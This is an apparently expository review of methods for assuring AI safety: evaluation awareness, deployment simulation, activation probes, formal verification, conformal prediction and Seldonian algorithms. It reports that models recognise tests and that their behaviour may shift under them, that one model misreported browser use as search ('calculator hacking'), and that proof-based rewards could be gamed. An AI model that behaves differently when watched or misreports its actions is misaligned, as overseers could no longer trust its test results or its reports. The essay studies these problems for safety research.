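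Asking a model about tests may make it more likely to judge a conversation to be one. If that raises every score equally, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, which is why Li and colleagues use AUROC. If the question mainly makes doubtful real conversations look like tests, the result will be inaccurate. The method also relies on honest answers, which nobody has verified. In addition, the real transcripts come from various models, and all the judges rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most lifelike. Differences between the writing models explained 11% of the variation in scores, so an uncorrected result partly reflects writing style.

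Some of what looks like recognizing a test may be familiarity with exam formats. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examined 37 open models with up to 32 billion weights, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. On ordinary chat transcripts, 24 of them beat chance, and the best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. When some real requests were made to look like exam questions and some tests like casual chat, the best score fell to 0.622, and Google's Gemma 2 9B dropped from 0.676 to 0.508. A model that reacts only to format is easier for testers to fool, but most safety tests have the format it reacts to.

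### Whether models act on it

A high detection score shows that a model can work out whether it is being tested when someone asks, but not that it considers this unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result. Nayan and colleagues tested behaviour separately by giving 35 models 200 harmful requests, with and without an added sentence about the situation. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, compared with 12.2% when the prompt stated that the situation was real and 13.2% when it stated that a grader would assess the answer.

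On average, announcing a test and announcing reality had almost the same effect, which does not fit the simple picture of a model that behaves well only when it is being tested. Individual models varied much more. Describing the situation as hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in Qwen2 7B but barely moved the overall average. In a separate experiment on one model, the same sort of description cut clear refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance hardly changed because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. At least among these open models, those that were better at recognising tests were less affected by how a harmful request was framed (a correlation of −0.79). But an announcement in the prompt may affect a model differently from a clue that it detects without being told.

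Developers have more direct evidence when a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation of why it withheld the full results of one set of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests were designed to get the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame somebody for a crime, and the model often remarked that the scenario looked like a test. Anthropic did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model for the same reason. Both decisions seem right, because good behaviour in a scenario the model has called fake is very weak evidence of how it would behave in a real one, even if nobody can show that the remark changed the outcome.

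### Tests built from real conversations

One response is to build the test from real conversations. In 2026 OpenAI introduced deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The researchers take a random sample of conversations with the previous model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks real replies to see whether the forecast was right.

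The researchers applied the simulation to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared it with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only forbidden content such as hate or extremism. When the real rate of such content changed by at least half between releases, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts did so in seven. Across all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the prompts in 16.

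For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories. It did better among the 11 categories whose rates changed by half or more, where it was more accurate in 8.

The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for a model using its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. Most of the error remained, so it came mainly from differences between the test set-up and the live service, and only slightly from changes in what users asked. Engineers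 may be able to fix such differences, but an error this large before a release could make a serious problem look negligible.

The method largely removed the signs of a test. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify whole transcripts, it labelled as tests 5.12% of the simulated ones, 5.38% of real conversations, and 99% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from people trying out the model or doing homework.

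Agents, which carry out long tasks using tools, are harder to simulate because an unreleased model cannot safely act on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. When that model had aids including the original session, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses, a judge asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, the judge chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

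Deployment simulation forecasts behavior only for the kind of traffic in the sample. OpenAI left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A more capable model may also attract uses that don't appear in old conversations. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Ordinary traffic doesn't replace elicitation either, because it contains few determined attackers with large budgets.

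Outsiders also lack access to the best data, which are private. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on it were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data, and were right about which of two models was better 64% of the time. That is good enough for a rough outside check.

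### Reading the model's internal signals

A model can process a prompt as a test without writing anything about it, so researchers also examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network produces as the model reads. They average the activations over many test prompts and over many real ones, then subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, and a detector called a probe scores a new prompt by how far its activations lie along that direction. Probes can detect information that is missing from the model's answers. When Nayan and colleagues reworded their questions, Gemma 2 9B's accuracy at recognising tests fell from 58% to 34%, but a probe trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98.

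Anthropic included such measurements in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on that report, internal signals indicated possible awareness of a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests. The signals appeared without any mention of a test in the text in 6.5% of conversation turns, whereas the model mentioned a test in only 1.1%, so a tester who read only the text would have missed most of the cases. Another 9.4% of turns were unclear. In June, Anthropic still called the rates of evaluation awareness in the later Claude Mythos 5 "significant".

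Researchers can also change the signal and measure the effect, which gives better evidence about cause than a correlation does. Nayan and colleagues added the direction to, or subtracted it from, the activations in three layers of Llama 3.1 8B. This changed the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, while random directions of the same size had no such effect. Surprisingly, the model became safer when pushed towards "real use" and less safe when pushed towards "test". Ordinary tests may therefore make this model look less safe than it is. Because this was one small model and another could react the opposite way, testers have to check which way the effect goes each time.

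Probes need access to a model's internals, which for most commercial models only the developer has. They can also detect the wrong feature. If all the test prompts in a probe's training set are exam questions and all the real ones are casual chats, the probe may detect exam questions rather than testing. Suppressing that signal would leave the model with other clues that it is being tested, and the testers might wrongly conclude that its good behaviour did not depend on those clues.

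## Mathematical proofs about trained networks

Unlike a test, a proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried. The goal is to prove that a frozen network's output satisfies a property P for every input in a set X. A single input in X whose output violates P disproves the claim. Evaluation awareness cannot distort the result, because the proof is based on the network's weights and not on a sample of its behaviour.

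### A network with two units

Many networks are built from units that apply ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A tiny example is the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1. One term is always zero and the other equals the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1.

A computer cannot try every number between −1 and 1. The simplest alternative, interval arithmetic, passes the whole range through the network. If x lies in [−1, 1], then ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie in [0, 1], so their sum, y, lies in [0, 2]. This upper bound is true but too weak, because the calculation allows both terms to be 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

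Splitting the range of x fixes this. For x in [−1, 0], the first term is zero and the second is at most 1, and for x in [0, 1] it is the other way round. Both halves give y ≤ 1, so the bound holds for every x in [−1, 1].

These proofs are difficult because there can be too many cases to check. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. Splitting the range of inputs into boxes is no better for pictures, because a small colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and halving the range of each gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

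Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete. They showed that such networks can encode logic puzzles with conditions like "A or B or not C". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(C − A − B) outputs 1 when the condition fails and 0 when it holds. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. This result covers the worst case, and many networks are easier to verify.

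### Bound propagation with branch and bound

Current tools replace the intervals with straight lines. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never rises above the line (1 + x)/2, and ReLU(−x) never rises above (1 − x)/2. Adding the two lines cancels x and leaves 1. This proves y ≤ 1 without splitting, because both bounds are written in terms of the same x.

Bound propagation uses straight lines to bound the output of each unit, layer by layer through the whole network. In a deep network the gaps between the units and their lines add up, and the final bound may be too weak to prove the claim. The tool then uses a method called branch and bound. It picks a unit that could be on or off and calculates new bounds for each case. It drops every case that the bounds prove and splits the others further. It often finishes after examining a tiny fraction of the combinations of on and off units, but sometimes it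 runs out of time.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, compared 13 tools on 3,373 problems in the main track. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which works as just described, settled 3,164 of them. The table gives its results on six of the 24 problem sets, with time limits between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per problem.

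| Network | Weights | Property | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | Suitable advice over a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class for all points near a sentence | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (100 classes) | 2.5–3.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after small pixel changes | 123 | 0 | 77 |
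| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Same label after small pixel changes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one or more pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The original checks on the aircraft problems took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools can now settle each of the 186 problems in under two minutes. For these tools, the type of network can matter more than its size. One tool proved every property of VGG16, though some of these let only a single pixel vary, but it left 77 problems open on transformers almost 2,000 times smaller. Transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, contain more kinds of curved functions, which are harder to enclose between lines. The largest language models are also more than a thousand times the size of VGG16.

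Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues include six networks trained this way. One, which sorts small pictures into ten classes, labels 84% of test pictures correctly. For 66% of the test pictures, the label is correct and provably stays the same when each colour value shifts by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained for shifts of up to 8 steps, labels 57% correctly, and for 35% the label is correct and provably stays the same under those larger shifts.

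Verification tools also have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers rejected, including the winner, whose single error came in a set with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 transformer properties hold. It may be right, but the designers of that set had removed almost every problem with a known counterexample, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. The organisers hope to eventually require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Even then, many proofs assume exact arithmetic, while the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers.

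### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing gives guarantees for much larger networks by changing how they classify. The operator adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a picture, runs the network on many noisy copies and takes the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out in 2019 how stable this vote is. If the top label has a probability p of more than one half under the noise, then no change to the picture smaller than

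R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it gives 1.28, so R is 0.64. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the values.

The formula works because a small change to the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, the region with the top label ends at a flat boundary perpendicular to the change. If that region contains a share p of the original cloud, the boundary lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the cloud's centre, and the vote is tied only when the change moves the centre that far.

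The operator has to estimate p, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the 3/n bound p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 2.75σ. A million copies with the same label would raise this only to about 4.5σ. The guarantee applies to the vote and not to the original network, so a service must also run the network many times for each request.

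More noise gives a larger radius but hides details the network needs. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture. For 49% of the pictures, their classifier was correct and provably stable against changes of size 0.5. With values running from 0 to 1, a change of that size can move one value by half its range, or all 150,528 values by about a third of a brightness step each.

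### Stable outputs and harmless outputs

Most of these proofs show that small changes to a particular input do not change the output, but that output can still be wrong. The pneumonia program that recognised hospital markings might well pass such a check if small changes to the pixels did not affect its use of the markings.

One reason researchers prove stability so often is that they can specify it exactly. "Every picture whose values are all within 2/255 of this one" defines a precise set of inputs, but nobody has a formula for every picture that contains a pedestrian. One set of problems in the competition avoids this difficulty by using a second network, which draws a road with a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tools check whether the estimated distance is close to the chosen one for every picture the second network can draw within a given range. The proof does not cover real roads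 that look different from the drawings.

Language is harder still. For the sentence classifiers in the table, the designers rephrased questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, and a language model turned each version into a list of numbers. X is the smallest box containing all versions of a sentence, and the classifier must give every point in the box the same class. The winning tool refuted 61% of these properties, though some of the counterexamples may not correspond to any sentence. A successful proof covers only the small classifier that recognises the question, not the language model or the chatbot's answer.

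Proofs come closer to guaranteeing safety when a system has only a few inputs and each has a physical meaning, as with the five inputs to the aircraft networks. One property Katz and colleagues checked is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this property is nearly what a pilot would want, but it assumes the sensor readings are correct and does not show that the two aircraft will miss each other.

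### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Proving that an output is harmless also requires a description of what the output will cause. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes a design with three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier calculates a guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model. For a power grid, the guarantee might be that an action has at most a 1% chance of overloading a line, and only actions verified to meet this limit would take effect.

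In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved nothing about the landing itself, which could still have failed because of a defective transistor. Dickson also argues that the most serious threats are too complex to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body of some 36 trillion cells, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Nobody could measure the starting state of a body or a brain precisely enough either. And someone who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the system they are connected to is the one the proof covers.

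Nora Ammann argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model can be correct without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees needs far less information than one that predicts the temperature itself. Similarly, checking that none of a virus's proteins can get it through the membrane of a human cell could show that the virus cannot infect people. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but such false alarms reduce the risk of missing a dangerous virus. Ammann adds that the guarantees can be probabilities, and that a monitor can switch to a simpler controller, itself proved safe, when observations don't match the model. To ensure that a proof applies to the machine being used, Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

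In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds compared biological proposals like the virus example to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. But a commenter on Dickson's essay pointed out that some proposals are much narrower than those Dickson attacks. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body.

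The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Ammann does not recommend the approach for chatbots, because language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally, and suggests power grids and supply chains instead. The two sides still dispute whether a model of a physical system can be cautious enough to be correct and still permit useful actions. Ammann's answer is reasonable in principle, but evidence for the model has to come from measurement. If engineers assume the temperature stays below 50 degrees because it did in 1,000 trials, the limits on test results from earlier sections apply to that assumption and to any proof that relies on it.

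The proposal's main test has been *Safeguarded AI*, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funding body. The £59 million programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple. It originally aimed to show AI running safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through such a gatekeeper. In November 2025 ARIA stopped the part that would have trained specialised AI. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models would probably soon have most of the necessary abilities.

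The programme moved further from its first aim in 2026. Ammann, now its director, writes in the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The £18 million set aside for training AI now goes to software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also cancelled its second round of projects on physical systems and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects instead. The programme is due to end in 2027. These changes are sensible if software security is the more urgent problem. But Dickson already accepted that proofs work for software, so the disputed claim about physical systems will get a much smaller test than ARIA first planned.

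### What Rice's theorem rules out

Some critics argue that the whole effort is mathematically impossible. *The Verification Gap*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody can verify the safety of general-purpose AI universally, and cites Rice's theorem of 1953 as one reason. The theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, not how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has the property.

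No checker can always tell whether a program will ever print a forbidden word. Suppose one could. For any program Q, one could write a new program that runs Q with its output hidden and then prints the word. The new program prints the word exactly when Q stops, so the checker would reveal whether Q stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs.

The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is safe, or building a checker that sometimes returns "don't know". An operator who rejects every program that gets this result will reject some safe programs but need never accept an unsafe one. Steve Omohundro, who proposed a similar approach with the physicist Max Tegmark, argues in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that engineers can design a system from the start to be verifiable.

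Rice's theorem does not apply to a frozen network with inputs of fixed size. Such a network always finishes after a known number of steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, so a computer could in principle check them all. The obstacle is the time this would take. The theorem becomes relevant for an agent that can write and run programs of any length, because it rules out a checker that judges every such program correctly. A developer can still limit the agent to programs that come with a proof.

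### Proofs written by AI

Ammann cites an American defence programme in which verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even while running on a helicopter with a crew. But experts had to write the proofs for such software, and the effort has grown steeply with the size of the system. AI is changing this. In 2026 AI systems wrote computer-checked proofs of mathematical theorems that had been open for decades, and the same skill applies to proofs about programs. The AI does not have to be trustworthy, because a small checking program goes through every step and rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

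AI has also made verification tools easier to build. A laboratory at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write one, Vibecheck, over two months. It came second in the 2026 competition, and the laboratory's older tool came eleventh. Vibecheck settled 3,108 problems, 56 fewer than the winner, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers.

AI may help less with proofs about trained networks than with proofs about ordinary software. A programmer usually has a reason for thinking that a piece of code works, and a proof can follow that reason, but training provides no such reason. Most computer scientists also believe that some true statements about networks have no short proof, and if they are right, no AI can find one for those statements. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends verifying the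 smaller components and interfaces around the large model rather than the model itself.

Making proofs easier to produce also does not make the specification correct. Suppose someone asks an AI for a program that sorts a list and specifies only that the output must be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is easy. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. For sorting, these two conditions are enough, and any programmer can check them. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives a much harder example, the condition that a program must never trigger an unknown bug in a database server elsewhere on the internet. Nobody could write that condition without describing all the other software the program might reach.

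Dalrymple argues that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. This is true of cheating within the specification, but an AI rewarded for proofs may still learn to exploit whatever the specification leaves out. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proving, and people must still understand and audit those. ARIA is funding tools that look for surprising cases a specification allows, such as the empty list. A person then has to decide whether each case is acceptable.

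## Learning methods with statistical guarantees

Proofs about networks become difficult when the network is large or when nobody can write down the inputs that matter. Statistical methods avoid both problems because they treat the network as a black box and need only a sample of cases with known answers. Unlike an ordinary test, they also use the sample to decide whether the system should give several answers, withhold an answer, or never go into use. Their guarantees are probabilities, and the meaning of each guarantee depends on what its probability is averaged over.

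### Conformal prediction

Most classifiers attach a probability to every possible label, but a network that assigns 90% probability to "fox squirrel" may be right much less than 90% of the time. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed, replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) sets out the usual method, which starts with n labelled pictures that the network did not see in training, called calibration cases. Each gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the correct label, so a high score means a bad mistake. If a is the permitted error rate, the threshold is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a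 new picture, the output is every label whose score is at or below the threshold.

With n = 99 and a = 0.1, the formula gives 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the output for a new picture is the set of all labels with a probability of at least 15%. If the network gives 55% to fox squirrel, 25% to grey fox and 12% to marmot, the set contains fox squirrel and grey fox. For a blurred picture with five labels at 18% each, the set contains all five.

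The proof needs one assumption, exchangeability. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable if reordering it never changes its probability. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card affects which ones remain. Independent draws from one fixed source are exchangeable too.

The new picture's true label also has a score, which nobody knows yet. If the 100 cases (the 99 calibration cases and the new one) are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest, which has probability 90/100. The true label is therefore in the set 90% of the time. Ties can only raise this figure, and the same argument works for any n and a.

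The proof does not depend on the network's accuracy. A poor network produces large sets, and a set of all 1,000 possible labels is always correct but gives no useful information. Too little calibration data has the same effect. With eight calibration cases, the formula requires the ninth smallest score, but there are only eight, so the method must output every label to keep its guarantee.

### What the 90% is an average over

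The 90% coverage is partly an average over possible sets of calibration cases, but a hospital normally draws only one set. Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that 1,000 calibration cases usually give a true coverage between 88% and 92%. With 99 cases, the same formula gives a spread about three times as wide. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that doctors and regulators can easily overlook this, because the guarantee seems to apply to their particular system.

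The 90% is also an average over people. Suppose the sets are right 95% of the time for a majority group that makes up nine-tenths of patients, but only 45% of the time for everyone else. Overall coverage is still 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. Angelopoulos and Bates give a more extreme example, in which the sets are always right for one group and never right for the other.

If the groups are known in advance, calibrating each one separately gives each its own 90% guarantee. A similar method gives a separate guarantee for each true diagnosis, even though the diagnosis is unknown when the set is made. "Cancer" goes into the set if its score is below a threshold calculated only from past cancer patients, and "normal" has its own threshold. A clinic would probably care more about this guarantee than about the overall one, since a set that omits "cancer" for a patient who has it may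 delay treatment.

However, each group needs enough calibration cases, so the groups cannot shrink indefinitely. Ideally, coverage would be 90% for every individual patient, but *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (2019) cites proofs that this is impossible without further assumptions. When the features are continuous, as age and blood pressure are, any method that achieved it would have to give ranges of infinite average length. This is because a patient with exactly the same measurements has almost certainly never appeared before, so the data cannot rule out that this patient is an exception. Researchers can get further by assuming that similar patients have similar outcomes, but then the guarantee depends on that assumption.

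### Versions for shifting data

Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, even if the network performs the same as before on each kind of patient. If the smaller group in the example grows from 10% to 30% of cases, overall coverage falls from 90% to 80%. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) describes this failure, which occurs whenever harder cases become more common.

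One repair is to reweight the calibration cases. If patients over 80 were 10% of the calibration cases but are 30% of current patients, each of their cases gets a weight of 3, and each younger patient's case gets a weight of 7/9. The threshold is then calculated from the weighted scores. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) states that the weights must be correct and that the relationship between a patient's features and the diagnosis must not have changed. In practice, users have to estimate the weights. For gradual drift, they can give recent cases more weight, but they lose the exact guarantee unless the drift is slight. Another approach, one of several surveyed in *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024), is to set the threshold for the worst shift within a specified range. This makes the prediction sets larger, and a shift outside the range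 still breaks the guarantee.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) make no assumption about how the data change in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method adjusts the permitted error rate after each case. For a 90% target, every miss lowers the rate by nine small steps, which makes the prediction sets larger, and every success raises it by one. The steps can balance only if about one case in ten is a miss, so the long-run coverage is 90% however the data change.

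The weakness of this guarantee is that it applies to the long run, not to the next case. A program that gave every possible label nine times and no label the tenth time would also be right 90% of the time. The method also has to receive the correct answer soon after each prediction. That is easy when predicting tomorrow's share prices, but much harder when predicting a cancer that may take years to appear.

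### Language models

A chatbot's answer is rarely one label from a list, so researchers use a more general version called conformal risk control. The user chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of a patient's conditions that the output omits. The method then finds the least cautious setting at which the average loss on the calibration cases is slightly below the target. For a target of 10% and 1,000 cases, Angelopoulos and Bates calculate that this average can be at most 9.91%. The method requires that the loss never rise as the setting becomes more cautious.

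A language model can be more cautious by withholding answers it is unsure of. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, calculates the smallest share it must withhold to meet a target error rate on the answers it gives. Suppose a model is wrong on 24% of questions and the target is 10%. In the best case, it withholds only wrong answers. After it withholds a share x, the error rate on the rest is (24% − x)/(100% − x), which reaches 10% when x is 15.6%. In general, the minimum x is (error − target)/(1 − target), and no statistical technique can lower it. The table applies this formula to the average error of five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights, which are far weaker than today's best.

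| Task | Average error | Least share to withhold for a 10% target |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting data into a fixed format | 3.3% | 0% |
| Humanities exam questions | 33.3% | 25.9% |
| Finding names in news text | 35.6% | 28.4% |
| Trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% |
| Questions people typed into a search engine | 80.4% | 78.2% |

The models' confidence averaged 74% to 97%, while their actual error ranged from 3% to 80%, so confidence was a bad guide to accuracy. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and strict error target, and the most successful of three statistical bounds could certify only 80 of them. Better models will make fewer errors and so need to withhold less, but the formula shows why calibration alone cannot make a weak model reliable.

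Kotte also calibrated models on one dataset and used them on another. The error exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers, and the adaptive method of Gibbs and Candès did no better at any of the seven step sizes tried. The adaptive method did help when the data changed gradually, reducing violations of the target from 60% to 4%. It seems unable to handle a sudden change of task, at least when the model's error on the new task starts above the target.

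The inputs can also shift because of other models. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested four language models on multiple-choice questions and calibrated the sets on answers the models gave alone. Coverage was 90.0%, as intended, but fell to 73.9% when the models saw other models unanimously give a wrong answer before answering. It held up in the other conditions tested, including those where the other models did not all make the same mistake. A company that calibrates a model working alone and then puts it in a team of agents could therefore lose the guarantee without changing the model or the questions.

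An average error rate can also hide serious errors when an agent uses tools. To send an email, for example, an agent fills in a recipient, a subject and a body. Text from an untrusted web page may influence the body but should never determine the recipient. If recipients are 2% of all the fields an agent fills in, an overall error rate of 1% could mean that half the recipients are wrong. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) gives each kind of field its own threshold and error limit, except for the rarest kinds, which it pools because they have too few cases. In tests with six language models, this method stayed within the separate limits more consistently than the other methods compared, including under attacks that adapted to the defence. The formal guarantee requires exchangeability or fresh calibration, so it does not cover the results under attack, which are experimental evidence.

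For longer answers, some methods split the text into claims, score each one and delete those that seem likely to be false. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) objects that the remaining text may be too disjointed to use. Another language model can rewrite the text to flow better, but may add new false claims after the check. The paper proposes making reliable answers more likely instead of deleting claims afterwards.

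### Seldonian algorithms

Conformal methods adjust the output of a finished system. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, built the guarantee into the training procedure, which may return no system. They call such procedures Seldonian, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels.

The user supplies a measure of harm, a limit on it, and the highest chance δ they will accept of exceeding that limit. The algorithm splits the data in two. In one version that Thomas and colleagues built, it uses 20% to choose a candidate that should perform well and pass the later test, and the other 80% to calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm releases the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

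The split makes a candidate less likely to pass by luck. If 100 unsafe candidates each had an independent 5% chance of looking safe on a given set of data, at least one would look safe 99% of the time, and an algorithm that searched for safe-looking candidates would find it. That candidate would have only a 5% chance of passing again on fresh data.

Suppose that the candidate causes harm in 1% of 10,000 test cases. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for independent measurements with known upper and lower limits, adds a margin of

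√(ln(1/δ) / (2m))

where m is the number of cases and each case counts as 0 or 1. For δ = 0.05, ln 20 is about 3, so the margin is √(3/20,000), or about 1.2%. We can then say with 95% confidence that the harm rate is at most about 2.2%. A user with a limit of 3% gets the system, and a user with a limit of 2% gets "No Solution Found", even though the true rate may well be 1%. With the same observed rate, about 15,000 cases would be enough to pass the 2% limit.

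The 95% refers to samples of data, not to the people affected. If many teams each ran the algorithm once on their own separate sample, no more than about 5% of them would release a system that exceeds the limit. Each later run on new data adds another chance of releasing such a system.

Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary. If none of the 10,000 cases showed harm, its upper bound on the harm rate would be 1.2%, forty times the 3/n bound. For the candidate with 1% observed harm, Student's t-test gives an upper bound of about 1.2% instead of 2.2%. The t-test assumes that the average follows a bell curve, which is only approximately true, so Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use it "quasi-Seldonian". In their artificial example about job applicants, the strict version needed around 300,000 cases to return a solution more than half the time. The t-test version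 needed around 10,000, and its error rate stayed below 5%.

### Grades and insulin

Thomas and colleagues first tried the idea on records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting each student's average grade over three semesters from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of 0.27 to 0.28 grade points on a four-point scale. The researchers set a limit of 0.05 on this gap. Their quasi-Seldonian algorithms produced gaps of 0.01 to 0.03, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

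An older approach changes the training score to penalize the gap. A large penalty reduced the gap to 0.04, but a penalty a tenth as large left it at 0.26, so the user would have had to guess the right size. With the Seldonian approach, the user states the limit on the gap directly, and the algorithm searches for a solution that meets it.

In a second experiment, the algorithms predicted whether a student's grade average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian versions broke the limits in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition and amount of data. Two well-known fairness methods each broke at least one of the limits. With little data, however, the Seldonian algorithms often returned nothing or a less accurate predictor.

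The medical experiment concerned insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes and used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. Before a meal, the patient injects a dose that depends partly on the grams of carbohydrate divided by a personal ratio. For a meal with 60 grams of carbohydrate, a ratio of 10 gives 6 units of insulin and a ratio of 8.5 gives about 7. For one simulated adult, a ratio of 10 was close to ideal, but 8.5 often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

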